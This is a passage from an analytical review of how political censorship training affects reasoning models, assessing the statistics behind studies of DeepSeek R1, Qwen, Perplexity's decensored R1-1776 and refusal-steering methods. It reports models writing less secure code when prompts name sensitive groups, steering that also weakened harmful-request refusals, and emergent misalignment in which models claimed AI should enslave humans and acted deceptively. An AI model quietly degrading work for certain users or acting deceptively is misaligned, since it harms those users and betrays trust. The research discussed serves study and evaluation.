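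MATH-500 is the only test on which the censored copies consistently did worse. The control scored 84.6% and the six others scored between 80.0% and 82.8%. For the copy with 30 Taiwan examples, the gap is 3.4 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.846 × 0.154 / 500 + 0.812 × 0.188 / 500) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points

The gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time.

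Both copies answered the same 500 problems, but this calculation treats them as if they had answered different ones. They probably found many of the same problems hard, so the real uncertainty from the choice of problems may be smaller. The censored copy solved 17 fewer problems than the control, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors if their results differed on only 60 problems. The published totals don't show how many problems they differed on.

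All six censored copies scored below the control, but this is only weak evidence that the censorship training lowered their scores. The six comparisons share a single control run, so one lucky control run would make every copy look worse. If the Taiwan examples had no effect, the control would still score highest of the seven about one time in seven, whereas six independent comparisons would all favor the control only one time in 64.

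The best statistical case for a real loss is that the six censored runs scored close together, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, while the control scored 3.2 points above their average. If the six runs are treated as repeats of the same experiment, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. However, this test showed the strongest sign of a loss among the three, and on GPQA the control tied for the lowest score.

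The scores across different numbers of censored examples suggest that the control scored high by chance. The copy trained with one Taiwan example among 1,001 scored 3.6 points below the control, the copy with 30 scored 3.4 points below it, and the copy with 20 had the best score of the six. If censored answers were damaging the model's mathematics, 30 of them should do more damage than one.

Results for similar models also vary between research groups. *Z1* (2025), a study of reasoning with code, lists a MATH-500 score of 79.2% for s1.1-7B, another small model trained on 1,000 reasoning examples from R1. That score is lower than those of all six censored copies, although s1.1-7B's training data had no added Taiwan answers. Differences in testing may account for much of the gap.

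The experiment rules out a collapse in mathematical ability but not a loss of a few points. The simplest way to settle the question would be to repeat the runs with different random seeds. If scores typically vary by about 1 point between runs, four control runs and four runs with 30 Taiwan examples would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 0.7 points, making a real loss of 3 points easy to see.

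### Spillover to other questions

The Taiwan examples had clearer effects outside the three tests. As the team added more of them, the model also censored more of 200 questions on ten other sensitive subjects. It also more often answered biology, chemistry and physics questions from the public OpenThoughts dataset without writing any reasoning. Naseh and colleagues chart both trends but don't state the exact rates.

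The format of the added examples could explain both effects. Fine-tuning makes each token of an example more likely to follow the text before it. In the 1,000 reasoning examples, a long trace follows the opening thinking tag, while in the Taiwan examples the closing tag follows immediately. Several rules fit this data. The model could learn to skip its reasoning when a question mentions Taiwan, when it concerns politics, or when it doesn't look like a difficult exam problem. A model that learned the last rule might also skip its reasoning on a simple chemistry question.

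If so, censorship itself may not have caused the spillover to science. The other copies differed from the control in two ways, political slogans and empty traces, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The team could have separated them by training another copy on 30 harmless questions with empty traces and correct answers. If that copy also skipped its reasoning on chemistry, the empty traces would be the cause. A copy trained on Taiwan slogans that followed a full trace would show the effect of the political content alone.

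It is also unclear whether skipping the reasoning made the science answers worse, because the team reports no accuracy scores for them. The model's score did not fall on GPQA, which covers the same three sciences. This is mildly reassuring, but a small effect would not show up in the score. If the model skipped its reasoning on a fifth of GPQA questions, and its accuracy on those dropped from 41.9% to the original model's 33.8%, its overall score would fall by only 1.6 points. The model might also skip its reasoning less often on questions as hard as GPQA's.

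Spillover between political subjects also appears in released models. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), reports that Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter, even when the questions were about other countries. This resembles the result of the Taiwan experiment, but the developers may have trained the models on those topics directly.

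### Slogans and refusals as training examples

Naseh and colleagues also tested whether the kind of censored answer matters. They trained three copies with 10 Taiwan examples each and measured how often each copy censored the 200 new Taiwan questions:

| The 10 Taiwan examples | New Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|
| Slogans, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| Slogans, one from each of 10 subtopics | 84.5% |
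| The same refusal every time | 98.5% |

The gap between the two sets of slogans is only five questions, which could easily be due to chance in the choice of test questions. The gap between refusals and randomly chosen slogans is 33 questions, far too large for chance to explain. The team suggests that a fixed sentence is easier for the model to memorise. A refusal is also easier for a judge to recognise, whereas a model that mixed slogans with some information could pass as uncensored.

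A developer who wanted reliable censorship from few examples would therefore do better to train on refusals. Yet R1 mostly gives slogans, so efficiency was probably not DeepSeek's main concern. The team reports no mathematics or science scores for the copy trained on refusals, so the experiment can't show whether refusals harm reasoning more than slogans do.

### How far the Taiwan result extends

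Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a Chinese chat model, and Alibaba may already have trained it to censor some subjects. If so, the control also had some censorship training, and the experiment measured only the effect of adding more. A Llama model would have been a better starting point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also much smaller than R1. A larger model might more easily learn a rule limited to Taiwan, or it might equally learn the broader rule more thoroughly.

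The team added examples on only one subject. A Chinese developer has to cover many, and training on dozens could affect the model's general habits more. The team also planned to test both mathematics and coding, but none of the three tests involves writing code.

The experiment also used only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning that penalised frank reasoning traces could have a different effect, since the model might learn to keep certain facts out of them without being trained on stock answers.

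### A much larger loss from safety refusals

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and found severe damage to the models' reasoning. The training covered harmful requests in general, not Chinese politics. They fine-tuned copies of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 1,000 harmful questions for five rounds. One copy learned from DirectRefusal, a dataset in which every answer has the same short reasoning trace, followed by a refusal. Another learned from SafeChain, whose answers have long traces.

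| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 42.8 points, leaving it below the score from before the model had learned to reason. That drop is too large to be due to chance. SafeChain lowered the score by 4.2 points, or about 2.2 standard errors, calculated as for the Taiwan experiment. In a repeat of the GPQA test with two other reasoning models, DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points.

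The result probably differs from the Taiwan experiment mainly because of the mix of training data. Naseh and colleagues trained their model on at least 33 reasoning examples for every censored one, so mathematics remained part of its training while it learned to censor. Huang and colleagues took a model that had already learned to reason and trained it only on harmful questions, so nothing in the training discouraged it from giving short traces and refusals to every kind of question. The scores alone don't show whether the model refused the mathematics problems, skipped its reasoning or reasoned badly.

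Huang and colleagues modelled their two stages on DeepSeek's account of R1. But R1's last stage rewarded correct reasoning as well as safety, so the Taiwan experiment is closer than theirs to R1's training in this respect. A company that added political refusals in a separate final step, without including reasoning problems, would run a greater risk of damaging the model's reasoning.

The short traces may well have caused the damage, since SafeChain also taught the model to refuse but lowered its MATH-500 score only about a tenth as much. But SafeChain taught refusal less thoroughly, which could also explain the smaller drop. The model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the test questions. A control with harmless questions and equally short traces would help here too. Short traces may not always be worse. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*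 (2026) cites a study in which safety training with shorter traces gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

Huang and colleagues suspect that it also matters which model wrote the examples. A distilled DeepSeek model generated SafeChain's text, and training on SafeChain lowered another distilled DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point, compared with 7 and 8 points for the two models from other developers. Text that resembles a model's own writing may change it less. But the test has only 198 questions, so this pattern could be noise.

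Researchers now measure this kind of loss with a simple subtraction, which *SAVeR²* (2026), a proposed method of safety training that aims to avoid it, writes out formally:

change in reasoning = reasoning score after safety training − reasoning score before it

If the result is negative, the loss is called the "safety tax". *SAVeR²* attributes the whole loss to safety training, but any further fine-tuning can change a model's scores. To attribute the loss to refusals, researchers would also have to compare the model with a copy given the same amount of training on something else.

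### Training on false claims

State-aligned answers can contain false statements, and training on these might harm reasoning in a different way from training on refusals. *Shape of Thought* (2025) suggests that training on falsehoods does not necessarily harm reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters only on worked solutions from stronger models that ended in a wrong answer. The fine-tuned models still got better at reasoning tasks, in some cases improving more than models trained on solutions written by people.

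One explanation the study offers is that many of the wrong solutions contained mostly valid steps that a model could still learn from. A slogan about Taiwan that follows an empty reasoning trace has no such steps. The result therefore makes it less likely that false conclusions are harmful in themselves, but it doesn't show that censored answers are harmless.

Other researchers have deliberately trained false beliefs into models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 generated documents for each false claim. One claim was that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they in fact rejected. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that invented conversations could implant a false fact as effectively as documents if the model trained on both sides of the conversation. These studies score how far a model adopts the claim, for example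 by asking it to choose between the true and false versions. Those scores don't show whether the model got worse at mathematics or logic.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most carefully controlled study of Chinese political material. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an American model that had seen very little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 news articles scripted by the Chinese government. They trained two other copies on the same number of documents, using state-controlled news on similar topics that the government had not scripted for one and ordinary Chinese web pages for the other. They then gave all the copies the same English fine-tuning so that the models could answer questions.

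Training on 6,400 scripted articles made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents had weaker effects. When the team asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

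Waight and colleagues measured political slant, but their design would also suit a study of reasoning. The two comparison copies separate the effect of government scripts from the effects of Chinese text and of extra training, which the Taiwan experiment could not do. The team also saved each copy after every 6,400 documents. Testing these saved copies on mathematics would show whether reasoning declines as a model is trained on more propaganda, and whether ordinary Chinese web pages have the same effect.

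## Do censored and uncensored versions of the same model score differently on tests?

DeepSeek published scores for several versions of R1, so we can compare the model before and after the company added its safety reward. The most relevant test is Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *DeepSeek-R1* also gives results for SimpleQA, a similar test in English. Each score is the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly:

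| Version | Training | Chinese SimpleQA | English SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning only | 66.4 | 30.3 |
| R1-Dev1 | Thousands of conversational examples | 58.8 | 17.8 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning after those examples | 64.2 | 28.2 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 66.9 | 24.9 |
| R1 | Final stage, with safety and helpfulness rewards | 63.7 | 30.1 |
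| DeepSeek-V3 | Separate chat model | 68.0 | 24.9 |

In the final stage, the Chinese score fell by 3.2 points while the English score rose by 5.2. An increase in refusals could explain the fall, because a refusal scores no higher than a wrong answer. A model that knows 67 out of 100 answers but refuses to give three of them scores 64, the same as if it had forgotten those three. Forgetting is less likely, since it would probably have lowered the English score too.

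But between Dev2 and Dev3, without a safety reward, the Chinese score also rose by 2.7 points while the English score fell by 3.3. A shift of this size could therefore come from other changes in the training. Even if refusals caused the whole drop, they may not have been political. DeepSeek's safety training also covered crime, discrimination and other harms, and it could have led the model to refuse a harmless question about a poison or a murder case.

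R1's reasoning scores did not fall in the final stage. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 95.4% to 97.3%, and its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rose from 1746 to 2029. But DeepSeek was still rewarding correct answers in mathematics and code, which could have hidden a small loss caused by the safety reward.

Training with other rewards did lower coding scores. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with and without a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. The reward left mathematics scores about the same but slightly lowered coding scores. In another run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while Codeforces performance declined. DeepSeek used its helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer risked this kind of decline. Comparing R1 with a version trained without only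 the safety reward would show whether that reward also lowers scores.

### Perplexity's decensored R1

Outside developers can try to remove the censorship from DeepSeek's models after training, though they can't rerun the training itself. To make R1-1776, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on this data. The company also released a decensored version of the 70-billion-parameter distilled model.

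To measure censorship, Perplexity wrote more than 1,000 test questions. Human annotators and language models judged whether each answer evaded the question or was overly sanitised. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* gives these scores for the distilled model:

| Test | Original | Decensored |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship on Chinese subjects | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| Perplexity's internal tests, average | 47.64 | 48.4 |
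| AIME 2024 | 70 | 70 |
| MATH-500 | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA | 65.2 | 65.05 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.52 | 88.40 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 84.55 | 84.83 |

Apart from censorship, the largest change in score is less than one point, on tests that Perplexity does not describe. Perplexity's *R1 1776* also reports that the full-size model performs on par with R1, and concludes that decensoring had no impact on core reasoning.

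The table rules out a large loss, but AIME and GPQA are small tests, so the scores could match even if there were a real change of a few points in either direction.

The comparison also seems to combine results from two companies. Perplexity says it measured the original model's MMLU and DROP scores itself because DeepSeek had not reported them. This implies that the original's AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA scores came from DeepSeek, while Perplexity tested the decensored model. If the two companies used different prompts or sampling settings, the comparison could hide a small loss or show one that isn't real. Perplexity also had an interest in showing that its product was as capable as the original.

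The original model's censorship score of 80.53 also depends on the test. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of the same distilled model's answers. Perplexity used different questions and counted sanitised answers as censored, but the prompt template may also have contributed to the gap. Template differences probably explain much of the disagreement about distilled models. If Perplexity measured censorship with one template and mathematics with another, its mathematics scores may come from a setting where the original model rarely skipped its reasoning.

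### Accuracy on the censored subjects

A model can keep its mathematics score and still give poor answers about Chinese politics. Perplexity's censorship score measures whether the model engages with a question, so a confident but false answer could pass.

Naseh and colleagues tested accuracy more directly by having two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, choose between R1-1776's answers and the answers R1 gave with its reasoning restored. Out of 600 questions, GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer on 349 and o3 chose it on 375. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, because if neither model were better, a judge would choose R1 on about 300 questions, with a standard error of 12.

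The team suggests that Perplexity's extra training may have made the model less factual. One R1-1776 answer supports this, since it described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a co-author of Charter 08, which he had only signed. Training a model to answer every sensitive question might make it more likely to fill gaps with plausible details.

The comparison doesn't show that the training caused the errors. The judges could have favoured answers for their style rather than their accuracy. Perplexity's settings might also have affected the results, because the team accessed R1-1776 through the company's API. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that a decensored model is accurate.

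### Refusals that returned in a compressed model

Developers often compress a model before offering it to users. One method is quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits. Rager and colleagues found that quantisation could bring censorship back in Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter model.

An automated crawler searched for refused topics. It wrote the opening of the model's reasoning, such as the start of a list of forbidden topics, and let the model continue. It then had the model write six requests about each new topic and counted the topic as refused if at least half of the attempts failed. The crawler used each refused topic as a starting point for finding more.

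The 8-bit version of the decensored model refused questions on ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and COVID-19, while the 16-bit version refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version left its reasoning trace empty and gave the same stock refusal as R1. The 16-bit version reasoned about the question and described the protests.

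A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the quantised model, although Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit one. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

One possible explanation is that Perplexity's training changed many weights only slightly, and rounding cancelled some of the changes. For example, if training moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.503 and the compressed format stored values only in steps of 0.01, both numbers would become 0.50 and the change would be lost. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the return of the same refusal suggests that Perplexity's training had suppressed the censorship without erasing it.

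If so, the decensored model is a poor stand-in for one that never had censorship training. Its weights may still be close to the original's, so any harm that censorship training did to its performance on other tasks may remain.

### Steering a model away from refusals

*Refusal Steering*, published in December 2025 by researchers at Multiverse Computing, describes a way to remove refusals without retraining the model, by slightly changing its activations as it generates text. The main test used Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, the Alibaba reasoning model that gave a balanced answer about young people's political views after steering.

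The researchers collected 1,497 politically sensitive prompts and 3,712 others, including mathematics, coding and ordinary conversation. A judge model rated the answers, counting state-aligned replies and evasions as refusals. The researchers then compared the model's activations on prompts it refused with those on prompts it answered:

direction = (C + λI)⁻¹ × (average activations before refusals − average activations before ordinary answers)

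C describes how much the activations vary across ordinary answers, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives less weight to differences in directions where ordinary answers already vary widely. For example, a difference of 2 with a variance of 4 counts as about 0.5, while a difference of 1 with a variance of 0.5 counts as about 2. This should help the method change refusals without changing the model's other behavior.

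The version with the fewest political refusals produced these results:

| Test | Original | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Political questions refused | 92.35% | 23.82% |
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 99% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.66% | 96.13% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.73% | 93.90% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.54% | 88.54% |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 75.06% | 75.31% |
| MMLU-Pro, philosophy | 72.95% | 69.54% |
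| MMLU-Pro, engineering | 76.88% | 67.70% |

The researchers consider the political refusals fully removed, because a model might reasonably decline the prompts that incite insurrection. They describe the general scores as mostly close to the original model's. The HumanEval score fell by only three problems out of 164, but the engineering score fell by 9.2 points.

The engineering loss is probably real, because all eight versions of the method that the researchers tried on this model lowered the engineering score, by between 2 and 9.2 points. Versions that removed more political refusals generally lost more points. The main exception lost 6 points while still refusing 67% of the political questions, but it also used the largest steering strength. This pattern suggests that the loss comes from pushing the activations away from their normal values, not from the model needing censorship to do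 engineering.

The method had a different side effect in two smaller Qwen models, each with 4 billion parameters. Their scores in mathematics, programming and engineering barely changed, but they refused fewer harmful requests. One model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 55% after steering, and the other's fell from 98% to 78%. The researchers suspect that small models represent political and safety refusals in similar ways, so removing one weakens the other. Size can't be the whole explanation, because some versions of the method also lowered the 80-billion-parameter model's refusal rate for harmful requests to between 81% and 87%.

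*Refusal Steering* measured whether the models answered political questions but did not check whether the answers were true. The omission matters because Casademunt and colleagues found that a Qwen model altered to stop refusing contradicted known facts in more of its responses.

### Interpretic's Qwen3.8-27B

Interpretic AI released its decensored version of Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October 2026. A language model classified 4 of the decensored version's 113 answers to sensitive questions as censored, compared with 98 for the original.

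According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has not published a paper or code. It does not name the judge model or say whether people checked any of the judgements. The company tested political questions only in Chinese and cautions that a substantive answer isn't always correct.

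The fall from 98 to 4 is far too large to be due to chance, so the edit changed how the model responds to these questions. But the account includes no scores for mathematics, coding or other general work, so it can't show whether removing the censorship made the model better or worse at anything else. Hirundo, which modified a Qwen coding model, reports that its version performed about as well as the original on ten other programming tasks.

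### What equal scores can show

Perplexity's decensored model did about as well as the original on mathematics and science tests. This suggests, within the precision of the tests, that the model can do this work equally well without censorship. The results also count against the idea that censorship constantly interferes with a model's reasoning, because removing the censorship should then have raised the scores.

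Equal scores say much less about what the original training cost. To measure that cost, researchers would need a third model, identical except that it had never had censorship training:

cost of censorship training = score of the never-censored model − score of the censored model

gain from decensoring = score of the decensored model − score of the censored model

Suppose the never-censored model would have scored 75 on a science test, and censorship training lowered this to 72. If a developer then removes the refusals but doesn't repair the damage, the decensored model also scores 72. Comparing the censored and decensored models would show no difference, even though the training lowered the score by 3 points. The comparison would give the same result if the training had done no damage and all three models scored 72.

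A real gain from removing censorship can also go unnoticed. Perplexity's method involved further training, which might have harmed the model. If decensoring added 2 points and the extra training took away 2, the scores would match. High scores also leave little room for improvement. Qwen3-Next already solved 96.66% of the GSM8K problems, so removing its censorship could have added at most 3.34 points.

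Most of these tests also don't cover the subjects on which the models are censored. An AIME problem about triangles involves nothing that a model was trained to refuse or answer with a slogan. MMLU covers a broader range of subjects, but its overall score could hide a serious problem in a few of them. If 1% of MMLU questions touched on censored subjects and censorship training made a model get half of those wrong, the model's overall score would fall by only half a percentage point.

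Chinese SimpleQA would be a more useful test for R1 and R1-1776 if researchers counted refusals and wrong answers separately. If R1-1776 recovered most of the 3.2 points that R1 lost in its final training stage, mainly by answering questions that R1 refused, that would suggest that refusals caused the loss. If R1-1776 still got those questions wrong, R1 might never have learned the facts, or the further training that produced R1-1776 might have damaged its knowledge of them.

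To measure how the original censorship training affected test scores, researchers need a comparison like the Taiwan experiment on a small Qwen model, in which some copies were never trained on the censored answers. DeepSeek could run this comparison at full scale by repeating R1's final training stage twice from the Dev3 version, once with political examples in the safety data and once without them.

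## Does a sensitive word in the prompt make unrelated work worse?

Standard tests rarely mention censored subjects, so researchers add a trigger word (a politically sensitive name or place) to a prompt whose task doesn't depend on it and check whether the model does worse. Most have looked at the security of code, since a login page should be equally secure whoever requests it.

### CrowdStrike's experiment with R1

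CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the full R1 model. The American security company ran the weights itself, so DeepSeek's service filter could not have affected the results.

The team wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. They varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. Every version began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and most went on to name a client, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The team ran every task five times with each of the 121 versions, which produced 250 responses per version and 30,250 per model.

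A language model rated the code in each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A company employee rated 85 randomly chosen responses by the same rules, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the system prompt mentioned no client, and 27.2% of the time when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives a rate of 16% for one of the Western models in the study, close to R1's 19%. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet made R1's code significantly less secure, and that the effects were often larger in a distilled Llama version of R1.

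In one example, the team asked R1 for PHP code (a common language for websites) to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure version when the prompt included no client. When the client was a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely and produced invalid PHP. Its output still included a claim that the code followed "PayPal's best practices".

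In the other example, R1 built a complete website for a Uyghur community, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page. It never added a check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read users' data. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. The same request for a football fan club produced milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gives no counts for them. The Uyghur prompt also contained several triggers, because the team had designed it to provoke the problem.

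### How strong is the Tibet result?

The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". If both rates come from 250 independent responses, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375, or 3.75 points

The gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

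The company picked this example from 121 versions of the prompt. If it had planned this one comparison in advance, the result would be fairly good evidence. But even if none of the clients had any effect, on average one or two of the other 120 versions would show a rise this large. Under a strict correction for 120 comparisons, the gap would have to be about 13 points to be significant by itself.

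The responses are not independent either, because they include five answers to each of the same 50 tasks under each version of the prompt. Some tasks are probably hard to do securely under any system prompt. Comparing the two versions task by task removes this variation and could strengthen the evidence. However, five answers to one task tend to share the same mistake, so they provide less information than answers to five different tasks. Treating them as independent could make the evidence look stronger than it is.

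The published rates don't show how the changes in vulnerable responses were spread across tasks, which affects how strong the evidence is. Suppose the Tibet prompt led to 20 more vulnerable responses out of 250, a gap of 8 percentage points. If 20 different tasks each produced one more, the gap would be about 5.7 standard errors when calculated task by task. If seven tasks instead went from always secure to always vulnerable and three went the other way, the net increase would still be 20, but the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors.

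The comparison also adds both an industrial control system and a Tibetan location, because the prompts behind the 19% baseline mention no client. R1 may write less secure code for industrial control systems wherever they are, for instance because this work involves older equipment. CrowdStrike's list of phrases includes an industrial control system and lets the location be left out, so the team could have compared that version with the Tibet one, but it doesn't publish the rate. It also doesn't give the Western models' vulnerability rates with the same triggers, which would show whether the effect is specific to R1.

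The judge could have widened the gap by rating code more harshly, or checking it more closely for flaws, when the response contained a word such as "Uyghurs". Mistakes unrelated to the client would usually make a real difference look smaller. A person checked 85 responses, too few to rule out this bias for any one trigger.

Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter carried by the policy site Lawfare, suspects that the company chose especially bad results. He points out that the 27% figure applies to one very specific scenario, and assumes that prompts about Taiwan, Hong Kong or other clients in Tibet did less harm.

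CrowdStrike's statement that several triggers had significant effects is the best reply to this criticism. The data could support that claim much better than the single example does. The total of 121 versions fits a design in which the team combined 12 client descriptions with nine places or groups, counting "none" as an entry in each list, and added 13 named organisations on their own. Tibet would then appear in 12 versions, which produced 3,000 responses. A gap of 3 percentage points between these and the 3,000 responses to prompts that named no place or group would be about three standard errors, before any allowance for clustering.

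However, the company doesn't say which statistical test it used, whether it corrected for the number of comparisons or how large the other effects were. R1 may well write somewhat less secure code when a prompt mentions these names, but the typical effect is probably smaller than the 27.2% figure suggests. Publishing all 121 rates, broken down by task, would largely resolve the question.

### Refusals after R1 has planned the code

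R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while the Western models almost always complied. This difference is much larger than the one in code security, and people can judge it without being experts.

Many of these were late refusals, like the one QwQ-32B gave about Tiananmen. R1's trace contained a detailed plan, often with system requirements and pieces of code. Sometimes it also included statements that Falun Gong was a sensitive group and that helping might be against policy, followed by a decision to focus on the technical side. The answer that followed was "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because it occurred in the raw weights with no filter around them.

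In these cases, R1 still worked on the problem despite the trigger. Its trace contained a usable plan, which would give a user who could read it most of what they needed, but R1 failed at the step from the plan to the answer. By contrast, R1 usually writes no reasoning at all when asked direct political questions. A coding task may be similar enough to R1's ordinary technical work to start a normal trace.

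The refusals also make the security results for Falun Gong harder to interpret. If R1 refused to write payment systems more often than simple scripts, the code it did write would come from an easier set of tasks. CrowdStrike does not explain how it treated refusals in its vulnerability rates, and counting them as secure responses would understate the share of vulnerable code.

### Emergent misalignment as an explanation

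CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated settings. The term comes from a paper by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code. According to the abstract, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the models then produced claims that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on prompts unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

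The proposed effect in R1 runs in the opposite direction, from political training to insecure code. It is also much more limited, because R1 writes competent code unless the prompt contains a sensitive name, whereas Betley and colleagues' models behaved badly on a wide range of prompts. In its more detailed account, CrowdStrike proposes that R1 learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, and that these associations make its responses worse. This explanation is simpler than emergent misalignment and could be true even if R1 has no general tendency to misbehave.

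CrowdStrike did not test either version. Its results could also be explained without ill will in the model. For example, R1 might reason less when the prompt contains a trigger. CrowdStrike found that reasoning models generally wrote more secure code than other models of the same size, so less reasoning could lead to more mistakes. The team had the reasoning traces and could have compared their lengths with and without the triggers.

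R1 might also match its code to the kind of client. Volunteers often build the websites of small campaign groups, and a model trained on such code may reproduce its weaknesses. The football club's website had milder flaws, which is some evidence against this explanation, since a fan club probably relies on volunteers too.

Naseh and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model on different numbers of censored answers about Taiwan. Researchers could use these copies for a direct test by asking each one to write code for a client in Taiwan and for one in Portugal. If the code for Taiwan got worse as the number of censored answers rose, while the code for Portugal stayed the same, the political training would be the likely cause. R1-1776, which matched R1 in mathematics after Perplexity removed its censorship, would also be a useful comparison.

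### Booz Allen's tests of newer models

In May 2026, the American consulting firm Booz Allen ran a similar study with newer models, testing four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* shows that the team reused the opening sentence of CrowdStrike's system prompt and several of its triggers, including a financial institution based in Tibet.

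But the main security result in Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) concerns a different kind of client. The firm compared code for a US government agency with code for an unnamed client. It also asked the models to do 20 coding jobs for the US government, many of them on subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as a reporting platform for Chinese dissidents. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) identifies which model had which result:

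| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government client | Refusals on politically sensitive jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | About +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% or less | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +20% or less | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The table shows little sign that the models that refuse most also have the largest change in code quality, which might be expected if censorship training made models write worse code for certain clients. MiniMax refused most often, but its code changed much less than Qwen's. Kimi refused a third of the sensitive jobs but wrote no worse code for the government. According to Help Net Security, Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude's. However, four Chinese models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two columns measure responses to different prompts.

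The security scores are based on little data. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model, spread over many clients and tasks. It repeated each test at most 15 times. Even a change of 130% could be partly due to a few unusually bad programs, and the main report gives no margins of error. The firm attributes the unscored tests to refusals, but refusals probably don't explain all of them. 70% of all tests went unscored, and even on the sensitive jobs, the highest average refusal rate for any of the five models was only 80%. Tests in which the models reviewed existing code probably account for some of the rest.

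Another statement in the appendix conflicts with the published figures. Many of the sensitive jobs had a second version that named Russia instead of China, to check whether the models objected to military work in general. Booz Allen writes that every Chinese developer's model completed the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". But DeepSeek V4-Pro's average refusal rate was 8%, so it could not have refused the Chinese version every time.

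The reasoning traces partly show how the newer models handle a trigger. When asked to build a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, DeepSeek V4-Pro noted in its trace that China bans the group and concluded that it was "better to decline". Unlike R1's late refusals, this refusal followed from what the model had written. On a missile-defence task, MiniMax quoted a rule against helping with military systems in its trace, but wrote the code anyway. The program tried to load six software packages that don't exist, and an automatic security scanner gave it more warnings than any of MiniMax's other responses to provocative prompts.

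Booz Allen treats the MiniMax case as a sign that models may write worse code, without saying so, for tasks their training discourages. But the case is a single response, and the rule the model quoted was about warfare, not Chinese politics. Missile software is also harder to write than a web page, so MiniMax's code should be compared with another model's attempt at the same task.

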